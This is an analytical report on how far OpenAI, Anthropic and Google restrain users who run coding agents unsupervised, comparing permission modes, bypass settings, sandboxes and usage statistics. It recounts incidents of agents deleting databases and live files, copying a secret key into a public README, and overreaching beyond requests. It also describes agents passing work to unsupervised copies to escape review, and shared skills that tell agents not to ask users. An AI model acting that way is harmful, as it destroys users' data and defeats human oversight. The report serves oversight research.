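# How far closed AI providers restrain reckless use of autonomous agents

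## The question and the background it needs

AI agents are programs in which a language model takes actions as well as producing text. They edit files, run commands, search the web and send messages, often for hours at a stretch. The strongest models are mostly available to the public only through the companies that built them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies can restrain customers who would let an agent work unwatched, using measures that range from product settings to closing accounts. Many people assume that they do, but it is less clear how far these measures affect such customers.

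One such customer, Imoto, describes his experiment in *I Let My Claude Code Agent Run for 24 Hours*. He gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the backlog of a side project, turned off all confirmation requests and went to bed. His laptop held live GitHub credentials, a login key for other machines and a file of secrets from an unrelated project. He reports that three things went wrong. An add-on whose name differed by one letter from one he trusted read the project's configuration files and contacted a stranger's server, which he noticed only because he happened to log outgoing traffic. The agent issued a delete command with part of its target path missing, but a protective wrapper he had put around that command stopped it. Later the agent copied a real access key into a README file meant for a public repository, but a check he had installed six months earlier for another purpose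 blocked the upload. Anthropic billed him $387.

This is an unconfirmed first-hand account, and some details are questionable. Imoto writes in one place that he had installed the rogue add-on two weeks earlier, and in another that the agent installed it forty minutes into the run. The delete command, as he prints it, would have removed a top-level folder that most computers do not have. The outline is still plausible. Claude Code asks for permission by default before it writes files or runs commands. Imoto turned that off with one command-line option, and from then on every safeguard that caught an error was one he had supplied himself.

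Other overnight runs have gone better. *Ralph Wiggum Loops* (2026) describes a nine-hour run in which three copies of Claude Code, started with the same option, completed 71 items of work. Results like this are a large part of why people run agents this way.

### Models, agent programs and providers

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which are fixed by training and which a suitable computer can use to turn one text into another. On its own, it cannot do anything to anyone's files. The agent program, the software around the model, carries out the actions. Examples include Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The model outputs text naming an action, such as running a command, and the agent program carries it out and feeds the result back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. *The Coming Loop* distinguishes this familiar loop from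 an outer one, in which surrounding software starts a new session whenever the agent would otherwise stop. The nine-hour run used an outer loop a few lines long.

A confirmation prompt asks the user whether the agent program should carry out an action the model has proposed. The user's permission mode determines which actions run immediately, which need review and which the program refuses. In a bypass mode, which products give names such as bypass permissions, Full Access, YOLO or Turbo, everything runs without confirmation. An allow rule lets one kind of command always run without confirmation. A sandbox limits the files and networks the agent can reach. The operating system or a container (a sealed-off environment for running software) enforces this limit, so it does not depend on anyone's answer to a prompt.

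Agent programs usually talk to the model through an application programming interface (API). The program sends text over the internet to the provider's servers, which run the model and return its output, and the provider charges by volume. The model and the agent program can therefore come from different companies. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports such a case from Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software that rental businesses use to manage reservations and payments. An agent in Cursor, a programming tool from another company, was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 when it found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted a live database volume along with its backups. A third company, Railway, hosted the data.

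In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe how the European Union's AI Act divides duties among the model's provider, the provider of the system built on it and the organisation that deploys that system. They argue that agents widen the gaps in what each of these knows about the others. The division of duties matters here because Anthropic writes the confirmation prompts in Claude Code but not in Cursor, even when Cursor is running Claude.

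OpenAI, Anthropic and Google count as closed providers here because they keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access through an app or an API. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run if they have the hardware. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises earlier work by Solaiman that arranges release options on a gradient, from fully closed through staged release, hosted access and API access to downloadable weights and full openness. The developer gives up some control at each step.

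*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the clearest account of what a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. The chapter describes a model as both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. An API lets customers use the tool without holding the information needed to rebuild it, so the provider can monitor use, cut off customers who break its rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. A developer that has published the weights can do none of this, because other people already have copies and can retrain the model to remove the limits its developer built in.

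Partial restrictions on released models work badly. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final piece of code that produces text, because its output was often offensive. Users couldn't generate text unless they found replacement code online, which gave them a fully working model. Licence terms work little better, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models despite a licence that forbade it.

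### Reckless use, malicious use and mistakes

Reckless use means letting an agent take consequential actions with too little supervision or containment, without any wish to harm. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes an example from the engineer Steve Yegge, who enjoyed giving his coding agents more and more freedom to see how productive they could become. He gave one of them access to his live systems on Google Cloud, and it promptly wiped a database password and locked his network. Yegge himself called the practice of running agents with the permission checks off "dangerous and stupid".

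Malicious use means using a model to harm or defraud other people. Imoto mentions an April 2026 variant of the Shai-Hulud worm, a self-spreading program that steals software developers' credentials, and says an AI coding assistant wrote it. His claim is second-hand, but whoever commissioned the worm intended to steal credentials.

An honest mistake is an error the agent makes when the user has given it sensible instructions. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told Claude Code to copy his files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last included clearing out a test folder that contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk. The agent's cleanup followed them, deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes and wrecked the project's stored history. Commenters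 blamed the developer, with some justification, for keeping no remote backup, so it is not always easy to separate an agent's mistake from a user's carelessness.

The distinction matters because different controls catch different people. Usage policies and account monitoring target malicious use. Confirmation prompts and sandboxes mostly guard against the agent's errors, and they work only while the user leaves them on. A reckless user escapes both kinds of control because he has no malicious purpose to detect and has turned off the protections against error.

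Writing on regulation has much the same gap. Gardhouse and colleagues treat unreliable performance and malicious misuse as separate problems, and find that the EU's voluntary code for providers of general-purpose models includes extensive measures against misuse. Their scheme has no separate category for careless users. The closest is oversight, where they judge the AI Act ill-suited to systems built to run largely without people.

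But users who removed the checks are not to blame for every deleted database. Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* concludes that switched-off guardrails explain "maybe half" of its cases. Even that looks too high, since its own table lists guardrails as plainly off in only two of the nine and describes a third as an autonomous run with broad access. Adversa AI sells a product that monitors agents, so it has a commercial reason to stress failures that a user's own settings would not have prevented. Still, several of the cases it describes happened with a permission system running.

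Using a bypass mode is not reckless by itself. Anthropic's documentation, which Willison quotes in a piece on running agents in loops, warned that letting Claude run arbitrary commands could destroy or leak data, and advised people who skip the prompts to do so inside a container without internet access. Someone who follows that advice gives up supervision but keeps containment, whereas Imoto had neither to protect his credentials.

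### The argument under test

The common assumption about closed providers, set out in steps, runs as follows:

1. The most capable models are available only through providers.
2. Providers impose restraints on how people use those models.
3. The restraints bind incautious users.
4. Incautious users therefore run weaker models, or supervise their agents more than they otherwise would.

The argument seems to be a background belief that no author has defended in quite this form. Shevlane comes closest. He wants structured access to prevent harmful use "whether the harm is intended by the user or not", and he lists negligent disregard for risk, along with malice and competitive pressure, among the reasons people might rework a safe system into a dangerous one. His chapter therefore supports the view that a provider can restrain careless customers. His main example was GPT-3, an early OpenAI model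 available only to approved users, whose API customers had to meet safety standards before building products on it. A company that vets each customer is better placed to restrain careless ones than a company that sells to anybody with a payment card, and the argument holds only if providers use their powers on ordinary customers.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that the risks to people grow as users give an agent more control. If that is right, a provider that makes it easy to give up control adds to those risks, whatever its usage policy forbids.

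The best-known opposition comes from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* proposes treating AI like earlier general-purpose technologies. In a follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they dispute that controlling access to models can keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation. They say that open-weight models and widespread API access leave the public at most a few months behind the frontier, and that a defence that depends on a single chokepoint fails badly once somebody gets round it. They prefer resilience through better security in hospitals, schools and power grids, which helps wherever the attack comes from.

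The objection is aimed at government restriction and assumes an attacker, which limits how much it settles here. An attacker looks for a way round a control, so a gap anywhere can defeat it. A careless user just wants his work done and will often take whatever option is easiest, so a little friction could affect him more than it would a criminal. But the easiest option may equally be to turn the friction off, and in that case it makes little difference how far behind the open-weight models are.

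A second objection is that the restraints themselves depend on the user. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen could ask the user to approve actions as they came up, sixteen let the user limit what the agent could reach, and fourteen let the user write rules for it. Such restraints are common, but in each case the user approves the actions, sets the limits or writes the rules. Wang and colleagues think human judgment is indispensable but that its present form is badly broken, because a single programming task can trigger dozens of prompts and people end up approving without reading. The problem for the argument under test goes beyond fatigue, because a control that works by consulting the user relies on the user's caution, which an incautious user lacks.

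Another question is whether providers' restraint is aimed at the right place. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) argues that a substantial share of near-term cyber risk from AI depends on containment, which any organisation can practise on its own machines, and that regulators focus too much on the terms on which companies release models and too little on how people deploy them. Its main example is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents in that case belonged to OpenAI, which counts against the view that providers are more careful than their customers.

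### What would count as restraint

A provider can restrain agent use at seven points. Its contract with the customer includes a usage policy, which sets out what people may do with its models. Account enforcement means detecting breaches of that policy and warning, limiting or suspending the customer. Metering covers prices and rate limits, which cap requests, hours of use or tokens (the word fragments providers use to count text). The default settings of its agent program determine what a new user's agent may do without asking. Checks on its servers can stop a request before the model answers it or a reply before it reaches the customer. The model's training affects which instructions it will refuse and when it will pause to ask. Finally, the company decides whether to release a model, to whom, and whether to withdraw it later.

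Each of these restrains a user only if it changes what he does, compared with what he would have done without the provider. A prompt that he approves without reading doesn't change what he does, and neither does a rule telling him to watch the agent if he would have watched it anyway. The comparison also needs a specific alternative. For a customer like Imoto, the natural one is the same person, with the same laptop and habits, running an open-weight model in an agent program whose settings nobody else controls. Running a large open-weight model costs money too, so only the difference between that cost and his $387 bill could count as a restraint on long runs.

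On that test, a provider's effect can even be negative. An agent built on a weak model may get stuck after twenty minutes and need its user, whereas one built on a strong model can work through the night. A provider that sells the better model with an option to skip the prompts may therefore enable an unattended run that would otherwise have stalled. An assessment of the provider's effect should count such runs as well as whatever its defaults prevent.

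The answer also depends on which users are considered. A default setting might make most customers somewhat more careful without changing how the least careful behave. The majority has the most effect on the number of small accidents, but the few customers who turn off every safeguard could contribute more to the risk of a rare, large accident than all other customers combined. An average over all customers would hide the effect of those few.

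## Default permissions in Codex, Claude Code and Google's coding agents

Each provider sets default permissions that determine which of its coding agent's actions run immediately, which wait for approval and which are blocked. The defaults differ between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic and Google both changed theirs during 2026.

### Codex

OpenAI's Codex has two independent settings. The sandbox mode determines what the agent's commands can technically do, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three common values for each. In read-only mode, the agent can look at files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can edit files and run routine commands inside the project folder, or workspace. Danger-full-access mode removes the limits on both files and network access. Under the approval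 policy, Codex can ask before every command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask.

Codex's default permissions depend on the folder. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, Codex recommends workspace-write for folders under version control, with the agent asking the user before it exceeds that mode's limits. For other folders it recommends read-only. The difference is presumably because version control records each change, so the user can undo a bad edit. Network access is off by default in both cases.

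Besides the project folder, the workspace includes the computer's temporary directories, where the agent can also change files without asking. But the folder holding the version history and two folders holding Codex's own configuration stay read-only. Otherwise the agent could erase the history a user would need to repair its mistakes, or loosen its own settings.

Codex's sandbox restricts both its own edits and every program the agent launches, but its protection depends on the machine. On Linux, OpenAI asks users to install a small extra package, and without it Codex uses a helper that does not work on every system. Codex prints a warning at startup when the sandbox cannot run properly. The sandbox fails inside some containers, and OpenAI then advises users to rely on the container for isolation and give the agent full access within it.

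Because the two settings are separate, a user can turn off all approval prompts and keep the sandbox. The agent can then work all night without interrupting anyone, but it must do without anything outside the sandbox. This setup would have helped Imoto, because the rogue add-on would have had no network connection. But the agent could not have downloaded any add-on either, which may explain why people working on real projects choose looser settings.

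With full access, Codex runs without a sandbox and doesn't ask for approval. Users can turn it on with a single command-line option, also called "yolo", or from a menu below the message box in the desktop app. Web search normally uses copies of pages stored by OpenAI, but under full access it fetches live pages. This gives more scope for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read.

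Codex's option to bypass approvals and the sandbox leaves very few restrictions on what the agent can do to the machine. OpenAI describes this mode as "No sandbox; no approvals (not recommended)" and names no shell command that Codex would still hold back. It also writes that connected tools always need approval for an action they label as destructive, but does not explain whether this still applies under a policy of never asking. OpenAI warns users mostly through labels, putting "dangerously bypass" in the option's name and marking it as an elevated risk.

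Employers can forbid full access in Codex. Administrators can issue a requirements file that overrides users' own settings, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* includes a rule for such a file that permits only read-only and workspace-write access. Administrators can also set which network addresses agents may reach and turn off features such as browser use.

### Claude Code

Anthropic built Claude Code around questions about individual actions. In what it now calls Manual mode, the agent program stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Reading files in the project and running a built-in set of harmless commands need no permission. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes five alternatives:

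- Accept-edits mode lets the agent edit files and use common file commands inside the project without asking.
- Plan mode lets it investigate and propose changes, and normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan.
- Don't-ask mode refuses anything that would otherwise raise a question, which suits scripts with nobody watching.
- Auto mode hands the decisions to an automated reviewer, a second model that approves or blocks each action.
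- Bypass mode runs nearly everything at once.

Users can add rules that allow particular commands, deny them, or require Claude Code to ask before running them. Deny rules apply in every mode, including bypass. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. Instructions in the conversation or the project's instruction file affect what the model attempts, but not what the program permits.

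The rules match the text of a command, so a rule against uploading code catches the usual form of the upload command but misses the same command with an extra option in the middle. Anthropic therefore does not regard such a rule as a security boundary, and points people who need one to its sandbox for shell commands. The sandbox is separate from the permission modes, and users can combine the two.

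In Claude Code's auto mode, if a user types "don't push", the reviewer should block uploads until the user lifts the ban. But the reviewer rereads the conversation each time, so the ban can be lost if Claude Code drops that message when condensing a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for users who want a guarantee.

#### How the default changed

Anthropic first offered auto mode as an option that developers had to turn on, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained to administrators how to disable it. On 7 August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscriptions would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some would see a one-time question inviting them to switch. Auto mode stayed optional for Enterprise customers, people paying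 through the API, and those using Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic said it planned to make auto mode the default for these groups in the coming month.

Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has started terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan and provider. *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), a guide with a release list from the software vendor Morph, dates version 2.1.277 to 18 September, so this change came after that date, somewhat later than Anthropic had planned.

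Some sessions still start in Manual mode. These include sessions with older models that auto mode does not support, scripts that run Claude Code without a user present, and sessions in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. In scripts, Claude Code refuses any action that would need a user's approval unless the script's author has arranged for approval another way.

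On 22 October Anthropic extended the new default to most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. Enterprise customers had the new default in Claude Code by the autumn, but not yet in the other apps. Anthropic is to email Enterprise administrators before it reaches their organisations.

Whether the change tightens or loosens control depends on the user. In Manual mode, the user must approve nearly every consequential action, while in auto mode most actions go ahead and the reviewer blocks those it judges dangerous. The reviewer adds a check for users who approved every prompt without reading, but those who read each prompt carefully lose a chance to object unless they return to Manual mode, which takes one keystroke. Anthropic's stated reasons were that its reviewer caught more dangerous commands in testing than people did and that auto mode makes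 it more practical to leave a model working for hours. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

By default, the reviewer in auto mode is meant to block the agent from launching another autonomous agent in bypass mode, with neither human approval nor a sandbox. Without this rule, an agent blocked by the reviewer could hand the job to a second agent with no checks.

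#### What bypass mode leaves in place

Bypass mode removes the permission prompts and the reviewer. It also removes Claude Code's extra protection for sensitive files, such as the settings for the user's shell, code editor and Claude Code itself. Anthropic says the mode offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions, and still advises isolating the agent. It reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in this mode.

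Even in bypass mode, Claude Code applies deny rules and prompts the user before running a command that would delete what it calls a critical path. Critical paths include the root of the disk, any folder directly beneath it, the user's home folder, and the project folder and the folders that contain it. In a terminal, if nobody answers the prompt within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the deletion and the agent carries on. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code refuses further deletions of this kind without asking.

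This check would probably have helped in Imoto's case, because late-2026 versions of Claude Code treat the top-level folder in his delete command as critical. The prompt would have expired while Imoto slept, and the folder would have survived even without his protective wrapper. The check would not have addressed the rogue add-on or the leaked access key. Anthropic also warns that the check can miss some commands and covers only the two standard Unix commands for removing files and folders, so a short script that deletes the same files another way could get through.

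On Windows, Claude Code is stricter about the equivalent PowerShell command. In every mode, it blocks removal of a system folder or the home folder and doesn't let the user approve it. The user can still run the command in an ordinary terminal.

From version 2.1.311, Claude Code users can turn off even the deletion prompt in bypass mode. This was the last prompt Anthropic had kept in its least supervised mode. Users turn it off with a variable whose name contains the words "even more dangerously". Anthropic made this fairly awkward. The variable has no effect in a settings file or in the desktop app, and Claude Code prints a notice about it at startup.

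The first time someone starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, Claude Code shows a dialog asking the user to accept responsibility for whatever happens without permission checks. If the user declines, Claude Code closes. If the user accepts, it saves the answer and skips the dialog in later sessions, so even a daily user of the mode will normally see the warning only once. Scripted runs don't show the dialog.

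Claude Code also places some smaller obstacles in the way of bypass mode. A user has to enable the mode when starting a session and cannot switch to it partway through an ordinary one. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code refuses to start in bypass mode with full system-administrator rights unless it detects a sandbox. Since version 2.1.257, which Morph dates to 1 September, it also ignores requests for bypass mode in a project's own settings files, so people who download someone else's project don't inherit its author's choice.

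Administrators can disable bypass mode, auto mode or both. If they do so in centrally managed settings, Anthropic states, employees cannot override the decision.

### Gemini CLI and Antigravity

According to Google's *Core concepts* in February 2026, Gemini CLI, the company's command-line agent, asked by default before any action that could have an impact, such as writing a file or running a shell command. Auto-edit mode let it change files without asking, but it still asked before running commands. YOLO mode, captioned "High risk, high speed", ran every tool without asking. The sandbox, a container around the agent, was optional.

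Gemini CLI had a different kind of protection, checkpointing, which could save a snapshot of the project's files before the agent changed them so that the user could restore them. It did not depend on anyone reading an approval prompt, but it covered only the project's files.

Most individual users can no longer run Gemini CLI on their Google accounts. Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* on 19 May that on 18 June the tool would stop serving Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers and free users. Organisations with a licence and holders of paid API keys kept access. Google moved everyone else towards Antigravity, a family of products that includes a desktop app, a code editor and a command-line program.

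Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* shows that, by default, the command-line program asks the user before it runs terminal commands, does not allow access outside the workspace, and leaves the sandbox off. The Chinese edition of the tutorial, *親自體驗 Antigravity CLI*, lists four permission settings: request-review, proceed-in-sandbox, always-proceed and strict. Judging by its name, proceed-in-sandbox lets commands run without a prompt as long as the sandbox contains them. Always-proceed is the mode that bypasses review.

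With the sandbox off, Antigravity CLI's default leaves the user to decide whether a command runs, and a command the user approves without reading runs outside any container. Codex's default confines routine commands whether or not anyone looks at them.

In the desktop app, each project has its own security settings. Google says a new project inherits the user's general permissions, which the user can then change for that project alone. The settings include a security preset, lists of the files and websites the agent may reach, and a choice of connected tools.

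A July complaint on Google's developer forum gives some idea of which checks remain when a user picks the loosest options. In *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, x43 wrote that the app kept asking for permission every few seconds although Turbo mode was on. The reply explained that the app's Sandboxed mode reviews anything that touches files outside the user's trusted folders, that browser actions have a separate permission list that Turbo does not cover, and that some commands can run into a boundary check even under Full access. It then told the user how to remove these checks too.

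One thread about a possible fault is weak evidence of how Antigravity is meant to work. It does show that a provider comes under pressure from its own customers. x43 reasonably argued that the questions protected very little, because the agent was already in an isolated environment and its code was under version control. Neither the tutorial nor the forum reply mentions the rumoured "Vetted" preset, and there is no good reason yet to count it as released.

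Organisations have more control. Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings* describes a page where administrators can enforce security controls, turn Antigravity features on or off and choose which models are available. They can also remove the tools completely, according to Google Cloud's *Turn off AI developer tools*. It is less clear whether they can forbid only automatic execution. These controls require a business billing account, so they do not apply to someone who signs in with a personal Gmail address.

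### Deleting a folder outside the project

Suppose an agent is working in a project folder called "shop". The user never mentioned the neighbouring folder, "old-photos", but the agent decides it is clutter and proposes a shell command to delete it.

By default in a version-controlled project, Codex's sandbox stops the command from changing anything outside the workspace, and Codex has to ask the user for approval to go further. If he approves, the command deletes the photographs. If he has told Codex never to ask but kept the sandbox, the deletion fails. Under full access, it succeeds at once. If the agent had picked a folder in the computer's temporary directory, Codex could have deleted it under the default settings without asking, because that directory counts as part of the workspace.

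In Manual mode, Claude Code shows the user the command and waits for approval. Accept-edits mode also waits, because it approves deletions only inside the project. In auto mode, the reviewer decides, and its default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session began. A general remark from the user that the agent may delete things would not lift the block, because the approval must name the action and its target. Bypass mode deletes the photographs immediately. The check on critical paths does not apply to the ordinary folder they are in, but it would apply if the agent tried to delete the folder that contains both "shop" and "old-photos".

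Gemini CLI asks before deleting the folder by default, and its auto-edit mode also asks because the deletion is a shell command. In YOLO mode it deletes the folder without asking, and a snapshot of the project would not restore the photographs because they were never part of the project. Antigravity CLI also asks by default. Under always-proceed it does not ask, and whether the folder is deleted may depend on whether the separate rule against access outside the workspace covers shell commands.

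The Windows junctions in the TechRadar report are a harder version of this problem. Neither a person reading that cleanup command nor a rule matching its text would have detected anything wrong. A sandbox is more likely to work here because the operating system checks the files that a command actually reaches.

| Agent program | Default in late 2026 | Bypass mode | Sandbox | Administrator lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
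| Codex | Works freely inside the project and asks before leaving it; read-only in folders without version control | Full access: no sandbox and no questions | On by default, with the network off | Yes, by limiting the permitted sandbox modes |
| Claude Code | Automated reviewer in interactive sessions; Manual mode in scripts and some organisations | Bypass permissions: deny rules and a check on critical deletions remain, and the user can turn the check off | Separate from the permission modes | Yes, for bypass mode and for auto mode |
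| Gemini CLI (organisations and paid API keys) | Asks before edits and commands | YOLO: runs all tools without asking | Optional | Not covered by the Google pages cited here |
| Antigravity | The command-line program asks before terminal commands | Always-proceed, or Turbo in the desktop app; some checks may remain | Off by default in the command-line program | Organisations can enforce security controls or remove the tools |

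The last column matters mainly to employees. A bank can choose to block its programmers from using bypass mode, with a setting the provider supplies. An individual subscriber is his own administrator, so only Imoto himself could have blocked his access to bypass mode. The providers impose a few limits directly, such as Anthropic's refusal to run bypass mode with full system rights, but they mostly let private customers remove whatever restrictions they like after one warning or none.

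### Programs that the defaults do not reach

Permission modes are part of the agent program, and a model behaves the same way in any program. A developer who calls the API from their own program gets the model without these modes. When the model proposes an action, the developer's code may ask a person to approve it, check it against a list of forbidden commands or run it immediately. The API does not require human approval.

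The same applies to products from other companies, so Claude Code's deny rules and deletion check did not apply to the PocketOS deletion, which happened in Cursor. Codex's checks are even less binding, because OpenAI publishes the source code and a programmer can build a copy without a check they dislike.

Anthropic offers a software kit for building other agents on top of Claude Code. Since version 2.1.302, a program built with the kit starts in Manual mode unless its author chooses another. If nobody has provided a way to give approval, Claude Code refuses actions that need it. The author can change this with one setting. Google and OpenAI can also run the agent on their own machines. Google's *Environments in managed agents* shows developers how to use the API to request an agent that works in a remote sandbox, and OpenAI's cloud version of Codex keeps the agent in an isolated container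 with the network off by default. A mistake there cannot delete a folder on the customer's laptop, but it can still damage any outside service that the customer has connected.

Anthropic has started to move one control out of the agent program. It describes a version of auto mode in which its servers review the agent's actions as part of the ordinary traffic between Claude Code and the model. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. This brings the check closer to the model, where in principle it could cover every customer. For now, Claude Code requests the review and acts on the result, and a user can set Claude Code to use its own reviewer instead. Developers who call the API from their own programs decide whether an action waits for anyone's approval.

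## How often users remove the checks, and what has gone wrong

Default settings restrain only the users who keep them, and many users change them. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how often this happens, all for Claude Code. OpenAI has described its own staff's habits, and the public evidence on Google's tools is mostly anecdotal.

### Approvals, allow rules and bypass mode

The main figures come from three Anthropic posts: *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March), and the August announcement making auto mode the default.

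| What Anthropic counted in Claude Code | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation prompts that users approved | 93%, later 97% | March and August 2026 |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% | August 2026 |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% | August 2026 |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command | 62% | August 2026 |
| Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% | June 2026 |
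| Sessions with full auto-approval, among users with fewer than 50 sessions | about 20% | February 2026 |
| Sessions with full auto-approval, among users with 750 sessions | over 40% | February 2026 |

Most approval prompts concern routine commands, so even a user who judged each one perfectly would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate that many people click through by reflex. That may well be true, but the rate alone can't distinguish reflex from judgement. The rejected plans are better evidence, because they suggest that users do object when a question gives them something to think about. But a user who rejects a plan may only want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

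A quarter of sessions use bypass mode, but that doesn't mean a quarter of users do, because the heaviest users start the most sessions. Some of these sessions presumably run in a container without internet access, as Anthropic advises, yet they count the same as Imoto's. The 62% figure is broader still, since it includes both people who once told Claude Code to stop asking about a test command and people who work in bypass mode every day. It therefore doesn't show how many users are reckless.

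Allow rules are easier to underestimate, because a rule can cover anything from one harmless command, such as the one that runs a project's tests, to nearly every command. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command outright and that another 43% have rules for an interpreter, a program such as Python or Node that runs whatever code it receives. The wording leaves open whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who writes an allow rule ends up permitting practically anything. If they are shares of rule writers, about half do.

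If a user tires of approving Python commands and allows them all, Claude Code still prompts the user before running a shell command that deletes a folder. But the agent can delete the same folder with a line of Python without triggering a prompt. The user has in effect turned off the check on deletions, probably without meaning to.

In June, the share of users with allow rules for shell commands was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, because they would let commands skip the reviewer, and restores them when the user switches to another mode. So a user who returns to Manual mode to supervise more closely also gets his old blanket permission back.

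All of these figures predate the August switch to auto mode. Fewer new users may now look for bypass mode, but the switch will have had the least effect on people who had already turned off the prompts, because they kept their setting.

OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users had rules allowing every command that begins with "python", but gives no percentage. One employee's settings always allowed the command that starts a second Codex session with neither sandbox nor approvals, so a supervised agent could pass its work to an unsupervised one without asking. These users work for the company that makes Codex, so they probably didn't choose these settings out of ignorance of the product.

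Friction is a likelier reason for removing the checks. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have stopped the work until a person approved it. That is about one interruption for every fourteen actions, even with a sandbox that spares the user most questions.

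Google's customers show the same impatience, but public evidence doesn't show how many feel this way. The complaint by x43 about prompts in Turbo mode is one example. Volunteers have written add-ons that accept Antigravity's prompts automatically. Download counts for these add-ons are an unreliable measure of how common the practice is, though people sometimes cite them, because one person may install an add-on on three machines and another may remove it the same day.

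Anthropic published its August figures while arguing for auto mode, so it had a reason to make manual review look weak. But it also disclosed that a quarter of its customers' sessions begin with almost no checks, which it had a reason not to publicize. Independent research supports the general picture but doesn't reproduce the exact numbers.

### What people do with a prompt

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

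These are volunteers describing their own behaviour, and the researchers suspect that more people have grown careless than admit it. The answers are still compatible with Anthropic's 97%, since someone who reads every request can approve nearly all of them, much as someone who reads none will.

The survey also suggests that people give more attention to riskier requests. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. More than half said they would never grant an agent full administrator rights. If people really behave this way, approving routine prompts without much thought does little harm, as long as users can recognize the dangerous ones.

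*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file problems involving agents and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative. Prompts show the command but not what it will do to the files, so a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine whatever the script contains. The effect of the cleanup command in TechRadar's account was just as unclear.

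A larger group, 80 of the 290, involved actions that the user had auto-approved. According to the paper, users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Since these are all reports of problems, we can't tell from them how often auto-approval leads to one, only that it is common when agents damage files.

Researchers can measure attention more directly by planting actions that a user ought to refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action separately let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. This is much closer to a miss rate than Anthropic's 97%, although overreaching actions aren't always dangerous. Anthropic's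 own test, with 1,053 paid testers, found a far higher miss rate for clearly dangerous commands.

The experiment also tested whether people do better when they write their rules in advance, before they are tired or busy. In the first randomised sample, of 94 people, participants who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. Salerno and colleagues, summarising the study, note that people given the choice mostly set their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the action came up. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that reached them. The rule-writers saw a different selection of actions, so the approval rates aren't strictly comparable, but the results don't suggest that giving users more settings makes them more careful.

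### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

Users can also lose a check without changing a setting. Many agents load skills, which are folders of instructions for a particular kind of task. People copy skills from one another, and the agent reads a skill's instructions when a task matches it. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) searched 1.53 million distinct English-language skills from public GitHub repositories for lines that loosen human control over the agent, such as an instruction to proceed without asking the user.

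They labelled 2,097 lines by hand and trained a detector on most of them to classify the rest. About one skill in seventeen contained at least one loosening line. Nearly three times as many contained a line that tightened control, for instance by requiring the user's approval before the agent publishes anything. Of the loosening lines, 70.1% applied unconditionally, rather than, for example, only in a test environment or only after the user had agreed.

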